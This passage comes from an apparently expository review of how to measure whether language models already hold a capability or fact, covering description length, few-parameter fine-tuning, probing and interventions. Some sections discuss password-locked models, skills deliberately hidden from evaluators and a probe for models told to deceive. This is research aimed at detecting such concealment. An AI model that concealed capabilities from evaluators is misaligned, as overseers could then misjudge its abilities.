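Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show how EDL behaves. In the first, the labels are random. With four equally likely labels, a well-calibrated model needs 2 bits for each label it has not seen, both during training and afterwards, so its EDL is zero. A model that memorises its training labels may become confidently wrong about new ones. If its final codelength rises to 3 bits per label, 1,000 examples give an EDL of −1,000 bits. On average, EDL cannot be negative if no training step is expected to make the model worse on new data.

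A real model may not start out calibrated. The adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* got better at predicting unseen random sequences just by learning which tokens to expect. EDL would include that improvement, so it can be positive on random data even when there is no skill to learn.

In another toy model, only rare inputs require the capability. If it matters for 1% of questions and saves 5 bits on each, it saves 0.05 bits per question on average. EDL on a broad mixture of questions could therefore be tiny even if the model had learned something important. Evaluators who care about one capability need a dataset in which every question requires it.

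The most useful toy model describes a task made up of $K$ separate concepts. The model has to see one example of a concept to learn it, and each example comes from a randomly chosen concept. If learning a concept saves $\Delta$ bits on each later question about it, then after $n$ examples

$$\mathrm{EDL}\approx K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

For 1,000 concepts and a saving of 5 bits, this gives:

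| Training examples | Share of concepts seen | Total EDL, bits | EDL per example, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 23 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1,321 | 1.32 |
| 1,790 | 83% | 2,671 | 1.49 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 4,998 | 0.50 |

At first, each extra example makes the whole dataset more useful because the final model can apply what it learned to more of the new questions. EDL per example peaks at about 1,790 examples, then falls as new examples repeat familiar concepts. The peak comes well before the model has seen every concept, which would take about 7,500 examples on average.

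Elicitation gives a different curve, in which EDL per example falls from the start because there is only one thing to learn. Suppose the model that needed 8, 2, 1 and 1 bits always has the same codelength for new answers as for the next training answer. Training on the first example alone then gives an EDL of 6 bits. Training on two gives 8 bits, or 4 per example, and training on all four gives 2 per example.

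The format of the answers can hide this difference. If the training answers all begin "The answer is", a model quickly learns to expect those words, whether or not it can do the task. EDL per example may therefore fall at first even when the model lacks the capability, and rise only once the model starts to learn the task itself. An evaluator who stopped too early would mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

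### How many bits one label can supply

A surprising yes-or-no label can supply much more than 1 bit. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so a "yes" label has a codelength of 10 bits. If the answer is "yes", the learner can rule out the other 1,023 rules and has gained 10 bits about which rule is right.

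But this will rarely happen, because the answer is almost always "no", which supplies only 0.0014 bits. The average over both answers is 0.011 bits, which is the entropy of the label. A question that divided the rules in half would supply 1 bit whatever the answer, and that is the most a yes-or-no question can supply on average.

Donoway and colleagues give two conflicting accounts. In one proposition, they state that a single example can contribute at most $\log_2 k$ or $\log_2 m$ bits to EDL, whichever is smaller, where $k$ is the number of possible labels and $m$ is the number of rules. With two labels, the limit would be 1 bit. This holds on average for a calibrated learner, but the surprising "yes" contributes 10 bits.

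In a later section, they write that a label can supply $\log_2 m$ bits regardless of its own entropy, which is true of the surprising "yes". They also write that the mutual information between the label and the rule can be that large, which is false because mutual information is an average and cannot exceed the label's entropy.

The main case of their proposition avoids the conflict only because it assumes that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that every possible label has the same number of rules predicting it. Each label then has exactly one rule, so $m=k$ and the two limits are the same.

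Eliciting a hidden capability doesn't require labels to supply more information than their entropy. If 1,024 rules would each produce a different written answer, one answer identifies the right rule and supplies 10 bits. This fits the results of Greenblatt and colleagues, who often needed one written demonstration to elicit a password-locked model's capability, but a few hundred multiple-choice ones.

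A small amount of information can also be useful many times. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer in English or French. One example answer in French supplies 1 bit about which language the user wants, and then saves 1 bit on every later answer, or 1,000 bits over 1,000 answers.

### Changing what a model already knows

The toy models show how EDL would behave under simple assumptions. *Bits That Count* tests EDL on real language models, and Donoway and colleagues preview some of the results. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

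As predicted, EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew when the researchers were eliciting a capability, but rose at first when they were teaching one. Randomly shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero, so training alone does not explain the original values.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured how much information it needed to learn the target task. The prior teaching cut this amount by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the teaching shape to the elicitation shape. Without this experiment, one could object that the tasks labelled as elicitation were just easier.

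However, the researchers had taught that skill openly and recently. The experiment shows that EDL responds to prior knowledge, but if someone trained a model to conceal a skill, that skill could be harder to bring out.

The researchers also found that a small adapter begins to perform worse than full fine-tuning at an EDL of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching.

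It is not clear why elicitation has such a low threshold, and Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation open. The adapters cannot have run out of storage capacity, because *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that LoRA adapters could store 2 to 3.4 bits of random data per parameter on a small model.

The thresholds may also depend on which layers the adapter is attached to. In the same study of memorisation, adapters attached to the layers that process each token separately stored 3.06 bits per parameter. Adapters of about the same size attached to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 2.03.

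### Capabilities unlocked by a few parameters

Training very few parameters also limits how much information training can add. Their total size in bits is a firm upper limit, whereas EDL is only an estimate.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 parameters could close up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning. Performance grew with the number of trained parameters along a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. This pattern held across several task types, model families and model sizes, including reasoning models. The parameter counts are upper limits, since a better choice of parameters might achieve the same performance with fewer. The paper presents the logistic relationship only as a possible way to distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching one.

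In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further by freezing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (8 billion parameters, according to their abstract) and adding fixed patterns to its weight matrices. They made the patterns by combining the main directions of each matrix with random numbers. They trained only how much of each pattern to add, and many matrices shared the same amounts.

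They tested the model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, after two kinds of training. In supervised training, the model learned from worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it made its own attempts and received a reward for each correct answer.

| Trained parameters | Score after reinforcement learning | Score after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
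| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. That is too small to hold a course in arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must have come from the original model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed only the style of the answers, perhaps by making them longer.

The size of the improvement depends on the test, though. In another of their experiments, the untrained model scored 88.2%, a figure taken from earlier researchers, and training 13 parameters raised it to 91.8%, an improvement of less than 4 points instead of 15. Harder tests left more room for improvement. Across six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from full training.

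A small update can also take a lot of information to find. The GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data. Each of those 90,000 attempts was marked right or wrong, so the training used up to 90,000 bits of feedback to choose 208 bits of settings. The 208 bits limit how much the training added to the model, but they don't measure how hard it would be for someone else to find the same update.

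Llama models generally needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's original training included similar problems. Larger Qwen models needed fewer parameters than smaller ones. All of these experiments were in mathematics, so the results may differ in other subjects.

### Why the training method matters

Morris and colleagues report that supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. If we judged only by the size of the supervised update, we might mistakenly conclude that the model lacked knowledge it already largely had.

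They suggest that supervised training makes a model absorb irrelevant details, such as the exact wording of a solution. A reward indicates only whether an attempt succeeded, so it contains less information, but all of it concerns the task.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* gives some support to this explanation. It compares supervised training with reinforcement learning on three-digit addition, which the original model got right 77% of the time. Both methods raised accuracy to about 94%, but supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, while reinforcement learning stored about 57.

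The researchers also hid random codes, which the model could not have known beforehand, in the training data for another task. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, but reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed the codes and so received almost no rewards for them. If this kind of reinforcement learning works quickly, the model could probably produce some correct answers before training.

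In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) studied which tokens reinforcement learning changes. They compared four pairs of models before and after this training on mathematics problems. At each position in the original model's answer, they checked which token the trained model would have chosen. The two models' choices differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, and the trained model's choice was almost always among the original model's top five.

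A further test replaced the original model's choice with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, but that result was guaranteed. Both models always chose their most likely token, so making every replacement recreates the trained model's answer.

A small number of changed tokens doesn't prove that the original model had the capability either. A chess grandmaster might always choose one of a beginner's top five moves and differ from the beginner's first choice only a few times per game, but the beginner would still have a lot to learn about when to choose differently.

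The ReasonMaxxer training method provides better evidence. It collects a few hundred of the original model's attempts at tens of problems and marks each one right or wrong. It then trains the model to prefer the choices that led to correct answers, but only at points where the model was uncertain. The method matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks, across three model families. A few hundred right-or-wrong marks contain at most a few hundred bits, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. However, the method keeps only problems the model sometimes solves, so it cannot show what happens with those it never solves.

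We also need to know whether a small number of bits is per problem or in total. In the experiment by Rinberg and colleagues, a smaller model received ten bits of help from a larger one for each problem. Over 1,000 problems, that adds up to 10,000 bits, and the help came from a model that was better at the task, so we cannot compare those ten bits directly with 208 bits of settings that work on every problem.

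### Facts that a model half knows

Most of these experiments concern skills, but Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) studied individual facts in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination.

Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times, with some randomness in its answers. If at least one answer was correct, they counted the fact as latent knowledge. They then trained the model for 20 passes through the data and recorded when it first gave each correct code as its most likely answer.

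The model learned facts it had latent knowledge of after an average of 2.9 passes, compared with 11.4 for other facts. At any given time, it was about 2.7 times as likely to learn a given fact next if it had latent knowledge of it, after adjusting for how common the terms and codes were. Facts that the model had got right in at least 10% of its attempts took an average of one pass.

A simple test that required no training predicted which facts the model would learn quickly, but the model eventually learned most of the others too. By the end, it had learned 98.4% of the facts with latent knowledge and 69.7% of those without.

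We also can't be sure that the model knew nothing about the facts in that second group. If it gives the correct code for a fact 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that it will miss in all 50 attempts and the test will classify the fact as unknown. A correct answer with a probability of 1% has a codelength of 6.6 bits, compared with 14.2 bits for picking at random from the catalogue's 18,961 codes. By this measure, the model would already have more than half of the information it needed.

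The researchers also trained the model on codes from a second catalogue and tested it on 379 others that were not in the training set and that it had initially got wrong. It got 22 of them right at some point, mostly codes for which it had latent knowledge. These 22 are clearer cases of elicitation than the facts in the training set, because the training never supplied them.

### What cheap and expensive training show

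If a small amount of training produces a broad capability that is too large to fit into the training signal, the model must already have had most of it. Small facts can fit into the signal. A random two-digit code contains only 6.6 bits, and supervised training stored an average of 5.4 of them after the code had appeared four times in the training data, although the model had never known the code. So if a model produces a short password or a single number after a little training, that is weak evidence that it already knew it.

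A high EDL does not show that a capability was absent before training. The training method may have been inefficient, the demonstrations may have come from a weaker model, as in some of Greenblatt and colleagues' tests, or someone may have made the capability difficult to recover. An EDL of thousands of bits measures what one particular training run took, and a better run might have needed far fewer.

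Many cases will fall between the two extremes. In the toy model with 1,000 concepts, a model that lacks all of them would eventually absorb about 5,000 bits, and one that lacks only 100 would absorb about 500. We could describe the second model as having the capability or as missing part of it, and the mathematics sets no threshold between the two. The thresholds from the adapter experiments also leave a gap between about 0.1 and 1 bit per parameter.

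*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes four levels instead of two. At the first, training makes the model reliably do something it already does often. At the second, it makes a rare but achievable behaviour more common. The third changes how the model generates answers so that it can reach new ones, and the fourth requires new information, tools or ways of learning. The paper says reinforcement learning can help create capabilities, but attributes this to combining rewards with search, interaction or new information. These levels are more realistic than a choice between hidden and absent, but they don't supply a cut-off in bits either.

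### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test needs models whose training history is known. Researchers could train several copies of the same model, leaving all material about a skill out of the training data for one group and teaching the skill to a second. They could then hide the skill in the second group, using passwords for some models and more robust methods for others. A third group could learn 10%, 50% or 90% of the skill before the researchers hid it. All of the models would have to score at chance when the test began.

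A separate team, without knowing which model was which, would fine-tune all the models in the same way and measure EDL with datasets of different sizes. It would choose a cut-off using some of the models, then use it to classify the rest. The models in this second group should include skills and methods of hiding them that the team had not seen before, because otherwise the cut-off might work only for one method of hiding skills.

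Existing experiments cover parts of this design. *Bits That Count* varies what a model knows beforehand, Greenblatt and colleagues hid capabilities on purpose, and Taylor and colleagues had a team look for hidden capabilities without the team knowing where they were. Combining these experiments would show how often EDL gives the wrong answer.

The team should also try to classify the models by counting the training examples needed to reach a certain score, and by sampling 50 answers before training. Evaluators would have good reason to use EDL if it made fewer mistakes than these simpler methods on the unfamiliar models, but little reason to calculate it if they worked equally well. If some of the hidden skills took as many bits to recover as the absent ones took to teach, no cut-off based on that training method could reliably tell them apart.

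## Does information that can be decoded count as knowledge?

Probing, unlike fine-tuning, cannot teach a model the skill an evaluator is looking for, but the model may never use the information the probe finds.

Hewitt equates a system's knowledge with what it makes easier to predict, and argues that a system can know something without using it. On this view, knowledge depends on how much work remains for the reader. Hewitt borrows an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about two primes. One has the form $2^k-1$ for some given $k$, and the other is the next prime after it. Each description picks out a single number, but a computer can quickly write out the digits of the first, while Hewitt knows of no method guaranteed to find the second quickly. Hewitt would therefore claim to know the first prime but not the second.

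Hewitt also gives a practical reason for not requiring that the network itself use the information. Developers build other systems on top of trained networks, and those systems may use information that the original network did not use.

Critics reply that counting decodable information as knowledge makes the standard too easy to meet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that later layers may never use the property a probe finds. Donoway and colleagues likewise caution that excess description length does not measure "knowledge" in any philosophical sense. A model could absorb enough information to predict labels without meaningfully representing the concepts behind them.

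### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that don't help with their task. They trained networks on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another. For one version, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help the network choose an answer. They then probed the network for tense on other sentences, both past and present. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

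These are the probe accuracies for one type of network, where guessing would score 50%. Both versions of the training set were the same size:

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varies | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | New word vectors, property varies | New word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
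| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making a property useless for the task hardly changed the probe's accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when the network had to learn its word vectors from scratch, so much of the information had come from the pretrained vectors. Even without them, the probe did better than guessing.

In an artificial version, the network was trained to detect whether two strings of a's and b's started with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, and a probe could still detect it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer units encoded less about the "c" but did the main task equally well. A large network probably carries such details forward because its training doesn't reward discarding them.

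These networks were small and predate today's language models. But the experiments show that a probe can score highly on a property the network does not need for its task, so a high score alone is not evidence that the network uses the property.

### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested directly whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the model's activations. If the model relies on the property, removing it should make the model perform worse.

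They trained a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's last-layer activations, then erased the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with a new probe each time until a probe could do no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict the word from the edited activations.

Erasing any direction might harm the model, so they also erased the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second check, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final stage to see whether restoring that property alone would make up for the loss.

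BERT originally predicted 94% of the words correctly. (This is high because the words were visible in the input.) The results were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after erasing the property | Words predicted after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
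| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase far more accurately than always giving the most common answer, which is right 59% of the time. Yet erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the damage caused by erasing them. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation in general, but the results for the two phrase boundaries show that a model can encode information without using it at the layer where it was erased.

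The result also depends on the task. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's original training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than erasing random directions did.

The larger drops in the table are less reliable. For grammatical relations, the method erased 738 directions from activations that contain only 768 numbers, so BERT's failure afterwards is unsurprising. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. For grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech, they found that erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the property, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT uses either one.

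They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection erases one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE also erases few directions, and it provably removes everything a linear reader could use. After mean projection erased detailed parts of speech, BERT still predicted 65.4% of the words, compared with 93.9% after random erasure. With LEACE, the figures were 71.0% and 94.0%. So BERT does use parts of speech, but much less than the earlier drop to 12.3% suggested.

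### Changing a property

Researchers can also replace a property's value and check whether the model's answer changes to match. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this with birth years in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and looked at the probabilities for the next digit. Then they took a direction that a probe had found for birth year and replaced the person's value along it with another person's. If the model uses that direction, giving someone born in the 1920s the value of someone born in the 1980s should shift the model's prediction towards the 1980s.

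They compared an ordinary linear probe with a ridge probe, which penalises large weights, and with a direction trained to make the swaps work. The error in reading the birth year is on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1:

| How they found the direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the model's decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
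| Training on the swaps themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The ordinary probe decoded birth years most accurately, but swapping along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as making no swap.

A formula explains how this can happen. If we describe the activations by directions that are uncorrelated with one another, the weight that a probe gives each direction is

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

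Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. An ordinary probe has $\lambda=0$, so if a direction barely varies, even a small accidental covariance produces a very large weight, because $\sigma^2$ is tiny. The penalty keeps the denominator from becoming that small.

Overfitting probably made the ordinary probe look more accurate than it was, since the researchers fitted and scored it on the same 8,000 prompts and each activation had 4,096 numbers. But they found the same pattern in a toy transformer, using a dataset that contained every possible input up to a certain length. The ordinary probe's reading error in that test was about 40 times lower than the ridge probe's, and its error after an intervention was about 110 times higher.

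This is awkward for V-information because it uses the best predictor in the family. For linear predictors, it would favour the only direction in the table that had no effect. Emneby and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by testing its causal effect, and they would not have arrived at that strength from prediction scores alone.

Models with similarly high probe accuracy can also respond differently when their activations are changed. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probe accuracies of at least 99.9% at every layer of two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Changing the activations along one direction had a clear effect in Chameleon-7B but no detectable effect in BAGEL. Changing them along 16 directions in BAGEL did not produce a selective effect either.

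Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct will answer "True" or "False" when told to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both lists.

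When the researchers erased features that ranked highly on both lists, 13% to 27% of the answers changed, depending on how many features they erased. Erasing equally large sets that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and erasing random sets changed 1%. The difference was smaller on statements the researchers had not used for the rankings (12.2% against 8.5%).

Even the features that affected the answers may not represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, erasing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model's answers did not become more accurate. The features might just make the model more likely to answer "True".

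### Answers a model recognises but does not give

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and the score is the share of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. A model has hidden knowledge if some method that uses its activations scores higher than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

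One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, which makes the question harder. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability that Gemma-2-9B-Instruct would generate each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. When the model was asked whether each answer was true, its probability of replying "True" ranked five correctly. A linear probe of its activations ranked all eight correctly.

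The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe scored higher than every output-based method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best of these methods, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

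The probe is unlikely to have supplied these facts itself, because it was linear and the researchers trained it on different facts. It is also unlikely to have selected the added answers just because they were unusual. Its examples of right answers were the ones the models gave by default, so if anything, training should have biased it toward common answers.

But recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, for people as well as models. Some of this knowledge can also be reached by asking the model whether an answer is true. That worked better than the other output-based methods in every comparison, which explains why Llama's gap was so small. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples also raised average accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, while perfect selection would have reached 44.3%.

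Gekhman and colleagues also did not check related facts, such as whether a model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France. Their test changes nothing inside the model, so it shows that the information is available but not that the model uses it.

### When the reader has knowledge of its own

A linear probe contains very little information before training. Some newer tools instead describe a model's activations in words using a second language model, which already contains a great deal. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such descriptions reveal information from the model being studied or only from the second model.

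Patchscopes inserts the activation for one token into a second model, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for a whole text and trains the second model to answer questions about them. The test questions came from earlier research and covered facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. A copy of Llama given only the original text also scored 64%. Ministral 8B scored 68% from the text alone, higher than with either method.

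Li and colleagues then trained the first model on invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food. The first model learned these facts, but when the second model had not learned them, both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

They also tried the reverse, teaching the invented facts only to the second model. A faithful description of the first model's activations should then have scored zero, since that model had never learned the facts, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Lucky guesses may explain some of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes had many chances to produce the right one.

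The same mistake could affect a usable-information score if the predictive family includes large language models. Conditional probing can partly correct for this by subtracting what the reader could have predicted from the text alone. Li and colleagues' use of invented people provides a stronger check, because the researchers control which model has learned each fact.

### Philosophical criteria

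Philosophers have long debated when a physical state represents something. One tradition starts from the information a state carries, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if representing something is only carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. Probes would then be almost direct evidence that they do.

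If decodable information counts as knowledge, it is hard to explain how a network can make mistakes. Suppose that a network's activations enter a certain state when it is shown a cat, and also when it is shown a small dog at dusk. The state could mean "cat", in which case the network is sometimes wrong, or "cat or small dog at dusk", in which case it is always right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this Fodor's disjunction problem, after the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and says that every theory of representation must deal with it. Counting bits makes the problem worse because the state predicts the second description perfectly. Choosing the meaning about which the state carries the most information, relative to that meaning's entropy, would therefore always favour the reading on which the network makes no mistakes.

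Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires activations to do more than carry information about a property to count as representing it. The model must also use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The last criterion lets us explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation need not include this criterion, because misrepresentation alone explains nothing.

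Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a model's internal state is enough like a belief to be called one. They propose four standards, which a state can meet by degrees. It should be accurate on matters where we expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" do not both count as true. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works for geography and arithmetic. And the model should use it to produce its output.

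A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that it detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth in any practical dataset. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that identified true sentences with over 80% accuracy. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

A bit count can meet some of these criteria but not others:

| Criterion | What a bit count can establish |
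|---|---|
| Information | That a reader can predict the property from the activations |
| Accuracy | How well the decoded probabilities match the truth, on questions with known answers |
| Coherence | Only inconsistencies that make predictions worse on labelled examples |
| Uniformity | Whether one fixed probe still saves bits on a new subject |
| Use | Nothing without an intervention |
| Misrepresentation | Nothing without an intervention |

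High V-information does not show that a model's internal marking of statements as true or false is accurate. Suppose a model marks every true statement as false and every false one as true. A probe trained on the correct labels would learn to reverse the marks, and the V-information would be as high as if the model had been right every time. Training a new probe for each subject would likewise hide a reversal that occurred only in geography, so a fair test of uniformity has to use the same probe for every subject.

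Coherence can also apply where no codelength exists. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, so we cannot score a model's answer. But we can still check whether the probabilities it gives to "odd" and "even" add up to one.

### The causal test a score needs

Researchers should run an intervention test before citing a usable-information score as evidence that a model uses what it knows. They would replace the model's activations along the directions the probe relied on with those from an input where the property has a different value, then check whether the output changes to match that value. Swapping along random directions should not have the same effect, and answers to unrelated questions should not change.

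Removing the property is a useful first step, but a drop in performance could come from general damage. Swapping in a different value tests a more specific prediction. Damage might stop a model from giving someone's birth year, but it is unlikely to shift the answers consistently towards the right new decade. A successful swap also makes the model act on a false value, which is good evidence that the activations can misrepresent the property. Researchers can report the size of the effect in bits, as the change in the codelength of the implied answer, but they still have to intervene to measure it.

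A failed swap is evidence against only the directions that the researchers tried. In Llama-2-7B, the ordinary probe's direction had no effect, but the ridge probe found a direction that the model used.

The model does not act on hidden facts like those in Gekhman and colleagues' study in ordinary use, so the test for them is instead whether someone could get the model to use them. Researchers could prompt the model differently or train it lightly on some of the facts, then ask it about others they had left out. If it starts answering correctly, it had latent knowledge of those facts. If it doesn't, the score supports only the narrower claim that a reader can extract the information from the model's activations.

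## Do the numbers describe the model or its observer?

V-information depends on a choice of predictive family, excess description length on a choice of training method, and epiplexity on a choice of time limit. Changing any of these can change the score even when the model stays the same, so one could object that the score measures the choice as much as the model.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose we want to predict a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Representation A contains two random features, each 0 or 1, and the bit is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Representation B contains a single feature that equals the bit 80% of the time.

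A linear probe adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. With A, its totals for the two matching pairs, (0,0) and (1,1), always have the same sum as its totals for the two differing pairs, (0,1) and (1,0). It therefore cannot favour "1" for both differing pairs without also favouring it for at least one matching pair. Its log loss is lowest when it predicts 50% every time, so A has 0 bits of V-information for a linear probe. A network with two hidden units can compute the exclusive-or exactly, so A has 1 bit for that network.

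Both readers get the same amount from B:

$$1-\left(0.8\log_2\frac{1}{0.8}+0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.2}\right)=0.278\text{ bits}$$

| Reader | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Small network | 1 bit | 0.278 bits |

B ranks first under the linear probe, and A ranks first under the network. Both rankings are correct. Whitney and colleagues described a reversal in which the ranking changed with the number of labels, but this disagreement remains even with unlimited labels. It is also worse than the dependence of Kolmogorov complexity on the choice of machine, which changes the complexity by at most a constant. The probe and the network differ by 1 bit on every label, so they differ by a million bits over a million labels.

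The result also depends on which linear family is used. A linear rule that answers "1" unless both features are 0 gets 75% of A's labels right. An ordinary linear probe cannot get any usable information from this rule, because it would be most confident about (1,1), the one pair the rule gets wrong. If the family instead contained linear rules that gave every answer the same confidence, A would have 0.19 bits of usable information.

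### How large a probe should be

The ranking of real representations can also change with the probe. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) compared probes of many sizes in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For each combination of language, task and representation, they trained 100 linear probes with varying limits on their weights and 50 networks with up to five layers. They measured accuracy instead of bits.

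With the simplest linear probes, one-hot vectors, which only identify the word, beat BERT in every language. For parts of speech in English, one-hot vectors were best with simple probes, and BERT's relative ALBERT was best with complex ones. The comparison may have favoured the one-hot vectors, because the researchers trained them along with the probe and kept the other representations fixed. But word identity is also informative in this task, since looking up each word's tag from the training data gave 72% to 87% accuracy, depending on the language.

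The researchers concluded that choosing either the simplest probe or the most accurate one makes no sense, because the simplest mostly rewards a representation for identifying words, while the most accurate one measures what the sentence contains. They recommend plotting each representation's best accuracy at each level of probe complexity. If one representation's curve is higher everywhere, the ranking does not depend on the probe's complexity.

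The area under the curve gives a single score, but some measures of complexity have no upper limit, so someone has to set one. The researchers advise against reporting this score without the curve. They also point out that description length has the same problem, because it depends on which weights the sender and receiver expect in advance, and someone could choose those expectations to favour a particular probe.

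The comparison was clearer on a harder task, in which probes had to work out the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. BERT had a larger area than fastText in four of the five languages (0.57 against 0.40 in English), but not in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). Some of the dispute over probe size therefore came from using tasks in which context hardly mattered.

### How well scores agree

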